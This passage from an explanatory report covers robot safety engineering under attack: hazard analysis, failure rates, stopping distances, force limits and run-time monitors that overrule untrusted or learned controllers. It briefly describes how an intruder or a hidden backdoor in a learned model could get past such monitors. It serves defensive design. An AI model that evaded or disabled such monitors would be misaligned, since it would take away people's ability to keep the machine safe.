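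An intruder can invalidate two of these three answers. Engineers can give the lenient answer on avoidance for an arm that moves slowly into the hand-over area, but that answer is wrong as soon as somebody raises the arm's speed. The lenient answer on exposure applies to a cell that staff enter once a week, but an attacker can wait for the visit. Engineers who take attacks seriously should therefore accept a lenient answer only if it would still hold with an attacker in control of the main control software.

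After choosing protections, the engineers rate the hazards again, partly because a protection can create a new hazard. A fence keeps people out, but the arm could pin a maintenance worker against it.

### Remove, guard, warn

Engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they guard against it, and they warn people only about the risk that remains. In the welding cell, a turntable could carry parts in and out so that nobody has to reach into the arm's path. Rounded edges and a lighter arm would make a collision less harmful.

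Guarding includes automatic protections as well as fences. Gleirscher and colleagues vary the cell's response with the situation. If the operator approaches the hand-over area while the arm is bringing a part, the arm switches to limited force. If both are in the area, the arm stops but stays powered. If somebody walks into the cell, the welding machine switches off and the arm adjusts its speed to the person's distance. Work resumes only after the person has left and confirmed this on the operator panel.

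Warnings come last because they work only if people read them, remember them and act on them in time. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide from a German research institute for manufacturing, recommends training and safety shoes for people who work near humanoid robots, along with barriers, sensors and limits on speed and force. Employers can require their staff to complete the training and wear the shoes, but the maker of a delivery robot can't train the pedestrians the robot passes, so it has to do more through design and guarding.

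### How often a safety function may fail

Once a protective stop has a required level, engineers must show that it is reliable enough to meet it. IEC 61508, the general standard for automatic protections, uses Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) 1 to 4. For protections that work continuously or often, SILs and Performance Levels both correspond to permitted rates of dangerous failures, which leave the protection unable to act.

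| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | Average time to a failure at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | *a* | 1.1 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | *b* and *c* | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | *d* | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | *e* | 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – | 11,400 years |

The levels apply to a single safety function, such as stopping when someone enters, not to the whole robot. A robot with a SIL 3 emergency stop may have an obstacle detector with no rating.

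Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, quote an example from their employer, Siemens, of how often a conventional emergency stop fails dangerously. The button and its wiring contribute 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller 5.0, and the two switches that cut the motor power 1.45. The total is about 7.35 per billion hours, or one failure in 15,500 years of continuous running. A fleet of 10,000 machines would have about two such failures every three years. Each would affect one machine and could cause harm only if somebody needed the stop before a technician repaired it.

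Engineers calculate an emergency stop's average of one failure in 15,500 years from component data, the number of duplicate parts and the share of faults that the system detects by itself, not from observation. Under a related standard, IEC 62061, the result for the same equipment is 12.4 failures per billion hours, or about one every 9,200 years, mainly because the failure rate used for the two power switches is five times as high. Both results meet the top safety level for machinery, so the difference has no practical effect, but it shows how rough such numbers are.

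The calculation also allows for common-cause failures. The Siemens example assumes that one in ten dangerous failures of a duplicated part also disables the other part. That assumption is cautious for wear and dirt, but an intruder who can send the same command to both parts could make both fail every time.

These rates describe random hardware faults, but not design errors, learned behaviour or attacks, which can also cause injury. A design error, such as a stop function that responds to only one of two doors, is present in every machine from the first day and has no failure rate in the usual sense. IEC 61508 deals with such errors mainly through rules for specifying, reviewing and testing the design. Learned behaviour is harder to account for, because a detector that misses a crouching worker may have no hardware fault and be running just as it was trained. The likelihood of an attack depends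 on who wants to attack and what they can reach, so it can't be estimated from component data.

Ding and colleagues ran into this limit with a Unitree G1 humanoid. They could use established methods to assess the light curtain (a row of light beams that detects anyone crossing it) and the safety controller. But the last part of the stop relied on the robot's own balance software, which had no established failure rate, so they could not calculate a valid total failure rate for the whole stop.

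### Unsafe commands from working parts

Fault-tree analysis, a traditional method, starts with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it, linking them with "and" and "or". It works well for a broken part such as a brake, but is less useful when nothing breaks and a delivery robot misjudges a pedestrian's position because a correct message arrived late.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that many accidents come from unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly. Nancy Leveson, an American safety researcher, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to address such accidents. Analysts first decide which injuries and other losses to prevent. They then draw the machine as a set of control loops, look for commands that could be unsafe, work out how each could come about, and write requirements to prevent it.

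*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes a control loop in a surgical robot, in which software sends commands to the motors and receives readings from sensors on the joints. The software calculates each command using a process model, which is its stored estimate of the robot's current state. If that estimate is wrong, the software can command a dangerous movement even when its calculation is correct.

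A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is given in the wrong context, it is not given when needed, it is given at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or not long enough (*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, 2022). The table applies these to one command in the welding cell, "stop and stay still", and gives an accidental and a deliberate cause for each.

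| How the command is unsafe | What happens | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The arm moves while the operator is reaching in | Dirt on the scanner hides her | An intruder has shrunk the area the scanner watches |
| Given in the wrong situation | The arm stops while pressing her hand against the table, and holds it there | The designer assumed that a stationary arm is harmless | An intruder triggers the stop at that moment |
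| Given too late | The arm hits her before it stops | Heavy network traffic delays the signal | Someone floods the network |
| Ends too soon | The arm restarts while she is still there | A colleague presses reset without seeing her | An intruder sends a false reset |

Some requirements deal with both causes. One is that the arm stops whenever it goes a tenth of a second without a fresh "area clear" message, whatever is slowing the network. Another is that the operator can push the stationary arm away by hand, so she can free herself regardless of who or what stopped it.

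Moving the reset button to where the whole cell is visible prevents the colleague's mistake but not the false reset. To prevent the false reset, the safety controller must accept a reset only from the button's own wire. In Ding and colleagues' cell, the operator acknowledges a stop on an operator panel. This is normal practice, but an analyst filling in the deliberate column would check who else can reach the panel's software.

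STPA yields no probabilities, so it can't show that a risk is low enough. Its results also depend on who does the analysis, and Gleirscher and colleagues consider heavy reliance on expert opinion the main weakness of this whole family of methods. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), STPA's steps correspond clearly to engineered components but need reinterpreting for a neural network trained by trial and reward. An analyst can still list the dangerous commands, because the arm has a limited range of actions, but can't read the network's process model to find out why the network would issue one.

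### A login on the emergency stop

Safety and security specialists often mean different things by risk. Gleirscher and colleagues express safety risk as the likelihood of injury times its severity. Security specialists start with the threat and the attacker's access, and they count lost trade secrets and damaged reputation as well as harm to people. A security team could therefore rank a stolen welding program above a disabled scanner. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

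Gleirscher and colleagues favour letting the safety and security teams use their own methods but exchange results at agreed points. If the security team finds that anyone on the factory network can change the scanner's settings, for example, the safety team has to repeat its ratings. Another approach, in the technical report IEC TR 63069, is to draw a security perimeter and do the safety analysis inside it. This is convenient for a factory with a locked door and a firewall, but much less convincing for a robot that travels along the pavement and has several radios.

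Safety and security requirements can conflict directly. Requiring a login on an emergency stop would keep a saboteur from halting production, but it would also keep a visitor from stopping a robot arm that has caught a colleague's sleeve. The usual answer is to let anyone stop the machine but only authorised people restart it. That suits a welding arm but not a drug pump, because stopping the pump could harm the patient. A wireless stop button also needs protection against forged messages, so the robot should check the button's identity rather than that of the person pressing it.

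Security measures can create safety hazards. Locking an account after several wrong passwords, though sensible for email, lets an attacker shut an operator out of a control panel by entering wrong passwords on purpose. Gleirscher and colleagues add that access rules can block data that people need to stay safe, and that detailed security logging can slow time-critical software. One of their industrial partners uses robots for arc welding, where electrical interference could disrupt a wireless badge that proves who the operator is. If the robot accepts commands only while it detects the badge, this interference could leave the operator unable to control it.

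The balance also shifts after delivery. NIST puts the typical life of industrial control equipment at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. A robot arm's weight won't change in that time, but somebody may publish a new way into its controller at any time. Gleirscher and colleagues note that manufacturers don't routinely assess how a new security flaw affects safety and may lack the skills to do so.

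### Keeping a safe distance

A robot that stops when someone approaches has to start braking early enough to avoid hitting them. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while it moves towards her at 1.0 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to detect her and start braking, then another 0.3 seconds to slow to a stop at a steady rate.

She walks for the whole 0.4 seconds and covers 0.64 metres. The robot travels 0.10 metres before it starts braking. While braking it averages half its original speed, so it travels another 0.15 metres. The two need to be at least 0.89 metres apart when she comes into view, plus allowances for measurement error and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it.

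| Case | Person's movement | Robot before braking | Robot while braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction in 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| Reaction in 0.5 s | 1.28 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 m | 1.93 m |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 1.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 1.45 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.49 m |

A delay of 0.4 seconds, which would be minor when loading a web page, more than doubles the distance. If the engineers positioned the sensor based on a distance of 0.89 metres, a late signal is a safety fault even though every message arrives intact. An attacker can cause this fault by slowing the network, without breaking any encryption.

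ISO 13855, the standard for placing such sensors, calculates the minimum distance between the sensor and the hazard as S = K × T + C. K is the approach speed, fixed at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand, T is the total stopping time, and C is the allowance for reaching past the sensor. For a light curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 millimetres. Ding and colleagues point out that a walking robot can also approach the boundary, so its speed has to be added to the person's.

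They measured most of the delays in their own cell. The light curtain, input module and safety controller together took at most about 0.06 seconds, but the humanoid took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to a balanced halt. They give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walks 1.76 metres, more than the shorter side of their 3 by 1.5 metre cell.

The 1.1 seconds looks slightly optimistic. It matches the normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the system can wait as long as 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost and stops the robot. With the longer delay, the total is 1.27 seconds and the person walks 2.04 metres. The slowest stop in the twelve tests with a broken link took 1.3 seconds, which supports the 1.27-second estimate.

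The 192-millisecond limit also defends against deliberate delays, because an attacker who holds messages back for longer only stops the robot. It does not protect against forged messages. The safety protocol in this cell numbers each message and adds a checksum, which reveals accidental corruption, but an intruder who can write messages can also calculate a matching checksum. Engineers have to add cryptographic protection and include the time it takes in T.

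### How hard a robot may hit

A person and a robot assembling the same part can't keep a distance from each other, so engineers accept that contact will happen and limit its force. In the simplest model, the peak force of a collision is F = v√(mk), where v is the speed, m is the effective mass and k is the stiffness of the body part. Doubling the speed doubles the force, as does quadrupling the mass. Soft padding reduces the force by lowering the effective stiffness.

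The force limits differ by body region. Fraunhofer IPA quotes examples from the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, for brief collisions that don't leave the person trapped: 220 newtons for the abdomen, 280 for the hand and fingers, and 440 for the thigh and knee. These are thresholds for pain, not lasting injury. For scale, 220 newtons is about the weight of a 22-kilogram object.

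Researchers find such thresholds by hitting volunteers. Fraunhofer IFF's *Robots* describes a pendulum that strikes selected parts of the body with gradually varied energy. The tests have an ethics commission's approval and involve hospital physicians. Each test ends when the volunteer reaches a tolerable limit or feels moderate pain. *Test apparatus*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), explains that engineers check a real robot by letting it hit an instrument that imitates the body's mechanical properties. The instrument records pressure as well as force, because the same force hurts far more through a narrow edge than through a flat surface.

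In May 2026, Fraunhofer IPA (2026) announced a set of standardised tests for humanoid robots. The institute first applied the full set to a Unitree G1 delivered in May 2025, and reports that collision forces can exceed 500 newtons, far above the permitted pain thresholds. Its 2025 guide lists peak forces averaged over at least three trials. With the robot walking at about 1 metre per second, its belly hit the measuring instrument with about 530 newtons, its chest with 510 and its knee with 420. The highest figure is 2.4 times the threshold for a person's abdomen.

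The G1 is small, at 1.32 metres and 35 kilograms. The institute expects injuries from the robot's lighter collisions to heal, but doesn't rule out serious injury in individual cases. It warns that larger humanoids could cause permanent harm. Which part of a person the robot hits depends on the heights of both. The G1's chest would hit an adult around the waist and a small child in the face.

The arm tests show why engineers should measure impact force rather than extrapolate it. A downward strike at normal speed produced about 190 newtons, below the threshold for a hand. When the testers halved the time for the same movement, the force rose to about 500 newtons, not the 380 newtons the simple model predicts. Changing one number in a motion program can therefore turn an acceptable contact into one well above every threshold quoted here. The tested robot had no certified safety functions to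 keep such a change within limits, and an intruder could have changed the program through a Bluetooth flaw that has since been repaired.

Until 2025, the detailed rules for working beside robots were in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. It described four methods: stopping the robot while a person is in the shared area, letting the person guide the arm by hand, adjusting speed to distance, and limiting power and force. ISO 10218:2025 now includes these rules. ANSI, the US standards organisation, says the new edition also adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, and a maximum-force test for one of two new robot classes. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

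The new edition also clarifies that the assessment covers the whole application, including the tool and the part it holds. An arm that stays below 220 newtons with a rubber gripper may be unacceptable with a screwdriver. A robot labeled "collaborative" is therefore not necessarily safe for a particular job.

Part 2 of the standard, which covers applications, does not apply to places open to the public, according to its summary (ISO, 2025). Makers of delivery or household robots can use the thresholds as a starting point, but these were set for workers and may be too high for a toddler or a frail elderly person.

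### Limits that software can't raise

Gleirscher and colleagues distinguish protections that need control equipment from those that don't. For example, a force sensor can stop an arm only if the controller works, whereas a fence, a padded surface or a lightweight arm protects people without one. This difference matters when an intruder gets in over the network, because they can change a limit set in software but can't make a small motor stronger.

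A speed limit stored in the main control software is cheap and easy to adjust, but an intruder who controls that software can remove it. A separate safety controller is harder to reach, but its settings have to be kept separate too, because IOActive demonstrated that a collaborative arm's safety settings could be changed remotely. The owner can require a physical key at the machine for any change. An intruder can't remotely alter gears that limit how fast a joint turns, or a steel block that stops the arm from swinging over the operator's seat.

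A physical limit costs the owner little unless it also restricts useful work. A steel block that keeps a welding arm from passing over the operator's seat doesn't affect production if the arm has no reason to go there. But suppose an arm moves a part one metre, comes back, and spends four seconds gripping and releasing. At 1 metre per second the cycle takes 6 seconds. With gears that allow only 0.25 metres per second it takes 12, so the owner needs two arms for the same output. Gleirscher and colleagues report that many companies, unsure how to meet the rules for collaborative robots, go back to fences and separate shifts for people and robots, which defeats much of the purpose of buying such robots.

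For some jobs, no fixed limit is both safe and useful. A robot that lifts a 70-kilogram patient has to exert about 690 newtons, over three times the collision threshold for the abdomen, so motors too weak to hurt anyone couldn't lift the patient. A general-purpose household robot is the most difficult case because it may have to carry a heavy pot and later hand a child a cup. Its limits have to change with the situation, so it has to identify the situation correctly, and an intruder who controls the main computer must not be able to influence the result.

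## Monitors that overrule an untrusted controller

A run-time monitor is a simple trusted component that checks a complex controller while the machine runs and overrides it when necessary. It can enforce limits that change with the situation, such as a lower speed near an obstacle, even if the controller is faulty or an intruder has taken it over. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance.

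*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system added to the jets less than two years earlier detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did this without any information about why the aircraft was diving. A monitor on a robot can likewise stop a dangerous movement without establishing whether a software error or an intruder caused it.

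### Two controllers and a switch

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) credits it to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who described it in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has three parts:

- The *advanced controller* does the job well but is too complex for engineers to prove safe. It may be a neural network.
- The *fallback controller* does much less, perhaps only braking in a straight line, but is simple enough to verify thoroughly.
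- The *decision module* normally passes the advanced controller's commands to the motors. If they would lead to danger, it hands control to the fallback.

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes this arrangement on a drone. Both controllers continuously receive the sensor data and calculate their own motor commands, so the fallback's command is ready whenever the decision module switches to it.

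The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while the fallback can still keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if the machine is within all its safety limits, and recoverable if the fallback can keep it there from then on. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it isn't recoverable because the car would need about 125 metres to stop, even braking hard at 8 metres per second squared.

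Suppose a delivery robot is travelling towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a), or 1 metre, to stop. A decision module that checks ten times a second has to switch to braking earlier than that, because the robot may pass the 1-metre point just after a check. If the advanced controller is also accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the robot covers another 0.21 metres before the next check and is then moving at 2.2 metres per second, which takes 1.21 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch while at least 1.42 metres remain.

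According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module must make sure that the fallback has stabilised the machine before switching back to the untrusted controller, which it can do by enforcing a minimum waiting time. This works for a passing fault, but if an intruder caused the switch, the dangerous commands will resume after the wait, so a lock that only a person at the machine can release is safer.

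A short formula gives the states from which the fallback controller can recover when there is one robot and one wall, but engineers have to approximate those states for a two-armed robot carrying a tray. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this need to approximate as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. The fallback takes over too late if the estimate includes too many states, and keeps interrupting harmless work if it includes too few.

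### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the advanced controller's command completely. A safety filter changes the command only as much as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the machine's state, such as its position and speed. The safe region contains every state in which h(x) is at least 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the condition that a command must meet. In its simplest form, with a positive constant α, it is:

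dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets the machine use up its safety margin quickly while the margin is large, but more slowly as it shrinks. At h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all, so a machine that starts in the safe region stays there. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives a version for computers that work in steps, in which h may lose at most a fixed share of its value at each step. If that share is 10%, a margin of 1 metre can fall no lower than 0.9 metres after one step and 0.81 metres after two, and it never falls below zero.

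The choice of h matters a great deal. Using the distance to the wall seems natural, but *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) explains why it fails. A robot that is still moving when the distance reaches its limit has too much momentum to stop there. The solution is to subtract the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and a is the strongest braking available. With 2 metres of space, a speed of 2 metres per second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, h is 2 − 4/4, or 1 metre.

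The filter also needs to calculate how a command affects h. If u is the commanded acceleration, the distance shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance grows at rate vu/a, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives u ≤ a(αh/v − 1). With the figures above, that is u ≤ α − 2. The table shows what happens when the controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared.

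| α (per second) | Highest permitted acceleration | Command the filter issues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 m/s² | Brake at 1 m/s² |
| 2 | 0 | Hold the speed |
| 4 | +2 m/s² | Speed up at 0.5 m/s², as requested |

α therefore determines how early the robot starts to slow down. It does not change the point at which full braking becomes compulsory, because at h = 0 the formula gives u ≤ −a whatever α is. A low α makes the robot smooth but slow. A high α saves time but leaves the braking until late, when a small error in d matters more.

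In this example the filter corrects only one number, and it issues the permitted value closest to the requested one. A robot arm has a speed for each joint, so the filter looks for the set of permitted speeds with the smallest sum of squared differences from the requested speeds. If the controller requests a diagonal movement into a vase, the filter removes the part of the movement towards the vase and keeps the part that runs alongside it. If the requested movement is straight at the vase, the filter may remove all of it, and the arm then stops in front of the vase.

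### When the distance is wrong

Suppose a dirty lens or a laser aimed at the sensor makes it report 2 metres when only 0.8 metres remain. The filter still calculates h = 1 metre, but the true value is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 metres, and no command can prevent the collision.

Full braking would still be worthwhile, since it would cut the speed at impact to about 0.9 metres per second. But the filter's calculations, though mathematically correct, use the faulty distance reading and so don't trigger full braking. If α is 2, the reading stays 1.2 metres too long and the controller keeps commanding more speed, the filter slows the robot only gently. The robot then hits the wall at about 1.75 metres per second, with nearly four times the energy it would have had under full braking.

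A wrong model of the machine has the same effect. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance is 2 metres, so the true h is 0 when the filter calculates 1. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from it, and describe methods that allow for a range of possible behaviour. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) applies barrier functions to cars and makes its claim "under a clearly delineated set of assumptions". A manufacturer's claim that a robot is provably safe also depends on assumptions, which are worth reading first.

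### Keeping the monitor out of the attacker's reach

The guarantee also depends on the monitor working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three parts run on one computer, an operating system crash can stop the fallback and the decision module too. An intruder with full rights on that computer could stop them deliberately.

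University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a partial remedy in which one modern processor runs both a normal control environment and a separate secure one. Both environments depend on the same chip and on the software that keeps them apart. A second computer removes that dependence but costs more. In either case, the motors must accept commands only from the monitor, or an intruder can bypass it.

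The monitor's settings need equal protection. If an intruder changed the braking figure in the example from 2 to 20 metres per second squared, the filter would calculate a stopping distance of 10 centimetres instead of 1 metre and would approve commands that lead into the wall. IOActive attacked a robot arm in this way by changing its safety settings.

Independence is hardest to achieve in sensing. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) instead builds a filter that relies on the learned controller's own attention, the internal values that show which parts of the image the model is using. This saves computing because the filter reuses the model's work. But if the model overlooks a hand, the filter may overlook it too, and a hidden backdoor in the model could affect both. Such a filter may well prevent accidents, but it is a poor defence against someone who has tampered with the model.

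A bad controller is still unacceptable when it has a good monitor. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a monitor fails once in every 10,000 interventions. It would fail about once every 830 years if the controller needed overruling once a month, but once every 100 days if the controller needed overruling 100 times a day.

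### Tests on learned robot controllers

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier-function filter on a real Franka Panda robot arm. Two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. Each combination of model, task and method had 20 runs, all with an obstacle.

Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, though it often finished the task. With the filter there were no collisions, but π0.5 became almost useless. The table shows how often each model completed its task.

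| Model and task | No filter (always collides) | Filter, ordinary training | Filter, varied paths | Filter, avoidance training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to a gap in the training data. People had trained the models by guiding the arm along the direct path. When the filter pushed the arm aside, the arm reached positions missing from that data, and the model's next commands were unreliable. Adding demonstrations along curved and offset paths solved much of the problem, even though no obstacle blocked the arm in them and the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Demonstrations of avoiding an obstacle usually helped more.

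Better training did not make the filter unnecessary. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

The three filtered columns cover 240 runs without a collision. If those runs were independent, the 3/*n* rule puts the true collision rate probably below 1.25%. That is encouraging for a prototype, but at that rate a robot doing 400 such tasks a day could still average five collisions daily. The filter also modelled only the end of the arm and an obstacle on a table, so these results don't show whether it would prevent the robot's elbow from hitting someone standing beside it.

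In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) present a filter that protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They tested it with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with added obstacles, and compared it with their own version of an older filter that protects only the end of the arm. They ran each method 1,600 times.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
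|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Older filter | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Whole-arm filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Here filtering increased the overall success rate, because it prevented collisions that would have ruined the task. But in the group of tasks that changed which object the robot had to pick up, the whole-arm filter reduced completion from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some failures occurred when the model kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

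The choice between the two filters depends on how much harm a collision would do. The whole-arm filter had about a third as many collisions as the older one but completed fewer tasks. The older filter may be the better choice for a robot that stacks plastic cups, but its extra collisions would be hard to justify beside a person. Much of the whole-arm filter's improvement came from treating the held object as part of the robot, which matters for anyone standing near a robot that is carrying a long or sharp tool. Without that feature, 76.7% of runs had no collision.

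Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why 8.8% of runs still had a collision, although in theory a filter that covers the whole arm should prevent them all. First, the filter can't avoid an obstacle that no sensor observes. Second, it can't allow for an object that slips in the gripper after pickup. Third, objects in the simulator have invisible outlines that can extend beyond their visible surfaces, and touching one disturbs the arm, which then no longer moves at the speeds the filter commands. All three break an assumption behind the guarantee, and the first two would also occur in a real kitchen.

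Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real Franka FR3 arm. The arm put a banana in a bowl on a cluttered table, then did so twice more while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The filter corrected the arm's movement 150 times a second, so the method is fast enough for real hardware. They don't report how many trials they ran or how many failed, so the demonstration gives no collision rate.

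### Working on during an attack

*RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests to determine whether a robot should continue its task when an intruder has disabled part of the robot, which a movement filter doesn't determine. The software repeats these tests throughout an attack.

- *Disruption* is tolerable if none of the affected parts is essential to the current task or to a goal the robot must preserve.
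- *Degradation* is tolerable if the robot's estimated performance stays above a set threshold.
- *Mitigation* is feasible if countermeasures for some of the affected parts would make both disruption and degradation tolerable.

The robot carries on if it passes the first two tests. If it fails either, the software applies a countermeasure, and if there is none, the robot halts. (Whether halting is safe depends on the machine and its surroundings.)

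Imrell and colleagues tested this only in simulation, running eight attack scenarios on a PR2, a wheeled service robot with two arms. When an attack stopped both arms while the robot was driving to a destination, the robot kept driving. When an attack stopped the left wheels and no countermeasure was available, the robot halted. In another scenario, an attack slowed the left wheels and the left arm, the software restored the wheels, and the robot finished 1.8 seconds late.

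The performance estimate is e^(−p), where p is the sum of fixed penalties for each affected part. With a penalty of 0.04 for each arm, the estimate stayed above 0.9 after both arms stopped, and the robot continued. With a penalty of 0.20, it fell to 0.67, below the threshold of 0.72, and the robot halted. The two cases differed only in the penalty, which the researchers had chosen. The experiment therefore confirms that the program follows its own definitions, but not that it makes the right decision. Imrell and colleagues say the most immediate next step is to find realistic values.

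The tests also made the attacker's job harder than it would be in practice. They bypassed the attack detector, so the software was notified of every attack immediately. Countermeasures always worked, and the attacker could not reach the monitoring software. The outcome of a scenario with repeated attacks on essential parts is also unclear, because the results table lists the task as halted while the text describes it as completed.

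A performance score also doesn't measure danger. A robot whose arms have frozen may still drive to its destination well, but it shouldn't drive if it is carrying a pan of hot oil that it can't put down.

### The glass and the laptop

A robot can pour water over a laptop or put medicine in the wrong patient's tray without breaking any limit on speed or force. To catch such actions, a monitor has to check what they mean. Feng and colleagues want robots to have both this check and limits on movement.

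| | Check on movement | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Can the arm still stop before it hits something? | Should this liquid go on this object? |
| What it needs | Positions, speeds, braking ability | Recognition of the objects and knowledge of what could happen to them |
| What it misses | A slow pour over a laptop | A sensible plan carried out too fast |
| Available evidence | Proof, under stated assumptions | Mostly test results |

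The two can work together, with software recognising the laptop and a movement filter then keeping any open container out of the space above it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) develops this idea with filters that accept rules in ordinary words, including rules about the order of steps. In tests on 50 scenes per task, filters given the exact positions of obstacles preserved safety more reliably than filters that had to find them in camera images. Robots using the camera-based filters still collided often when grabbing or wiping. The camera-based results are more relevant to home robots, which rarely have exact positions.

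Even movement filters depend on objects being identified correctly once a robot has to touch things. To let a robot arm pick up a banana, Wilkinson and colleagues used image-recognition software to remove the banana from the filter's map of obstacles. If that software mistook a child's hand for the banana, the filter would treat the space the hand occupies as free.

### Does the monitor have to be as complex as the controller?

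The main objection to this approach is that a monitor able to judge every situation would have to recognise everything the controller recognises and predict the same consequences. It would then be as complex as the controller, and engineers could not prove either one safe.

Hobbs and colleagues reply that a monitor only has to check safety, not performance. Verifying it therefore gets no harder as the controller grows, and engineers needn't repeat the work when they update the controller. The braking formula is the same for a planner of 100 lines and a neural network with billions of parameters. This answers the objection for braking, but the monitor still needs a reliable value for d, the distance to the obstacle. A lidar can often measure it, and the monitor needn't identify the obstacle because the robot should stop whether it is a wall, a suitcase or a person. If the robot is supposed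 to touch some objects and not others, the monitor also has to tell them apart.

Engineers can also avoid proving the fallback controller safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of CPS* (2021) describes a monitor that instead checks whether each proposed sequence of commands is safe before the machine carries it out. If the check fails or takes too long, the machine switches to a stored safe sequence. In one case study, neural networks steering a group of F-16s caused a collision without the checks. With them, the aircraft avoided one another by flying in a pattern like a roundabout. Each check still relies on predicting how the aircraft will move, so the method would be harder to apply around a toddler, whose movements are much less predictable.

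In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) turn each hazard found during the analysis into a rule for a separate safety system, which blocks actions that break the rule, instead of trying to judge every situation. In experiments with a simulated service robot, they deliberately put faults in its sensors and controllers, and the safety system consistently identified and handled them. A list of such rules can be short enough to verify, but it covers only the hazards somebody thought of. If nobody listed the hazard of spilling water on a laptop, the safety system won't stop the robot from pouring water there.

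The objection is therefore weak for speed, force and stopping distance, which account for many of the ways a robot can injure someone. It is stronger for judging whether an action is sensible, because no simple monitor can do that in general. A check that attempts it should only be able to make the robot more cautious, never cancel a movement limit. Designers can also replace a broad prohibition with a narrow permission. For example, a robot that may pour only into a cup standing in a marked tray doesn't need to recognize a laptop to avoid pouring water on it, but the same rule prevents it from watering plants.

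## Stopping safely when nobody is there

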